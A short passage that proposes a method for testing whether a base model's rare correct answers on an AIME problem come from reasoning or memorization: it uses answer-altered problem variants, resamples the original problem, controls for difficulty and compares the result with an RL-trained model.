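Suppose a base model solves an AIME problem in 5 of 1,024 attempts. Researchers could write ten versions with different answers and draw 1,024 samples for each. A method that works equally well on all ten would produce about 50 correct answers in total, while uniform guessing would produce about 10. They should also count how often the original answer appears, as a sign of memorization.

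The original problem also needs new samples, because researchers would have chosen it for its earlier successes. The new versions must be equally difficult, since harder arithmetic could lower the success rate of a sound method. Testing the RL-trained model on the same versions would show whether its higher accuracy on the original problem carries over better than the base model's rare successes do.
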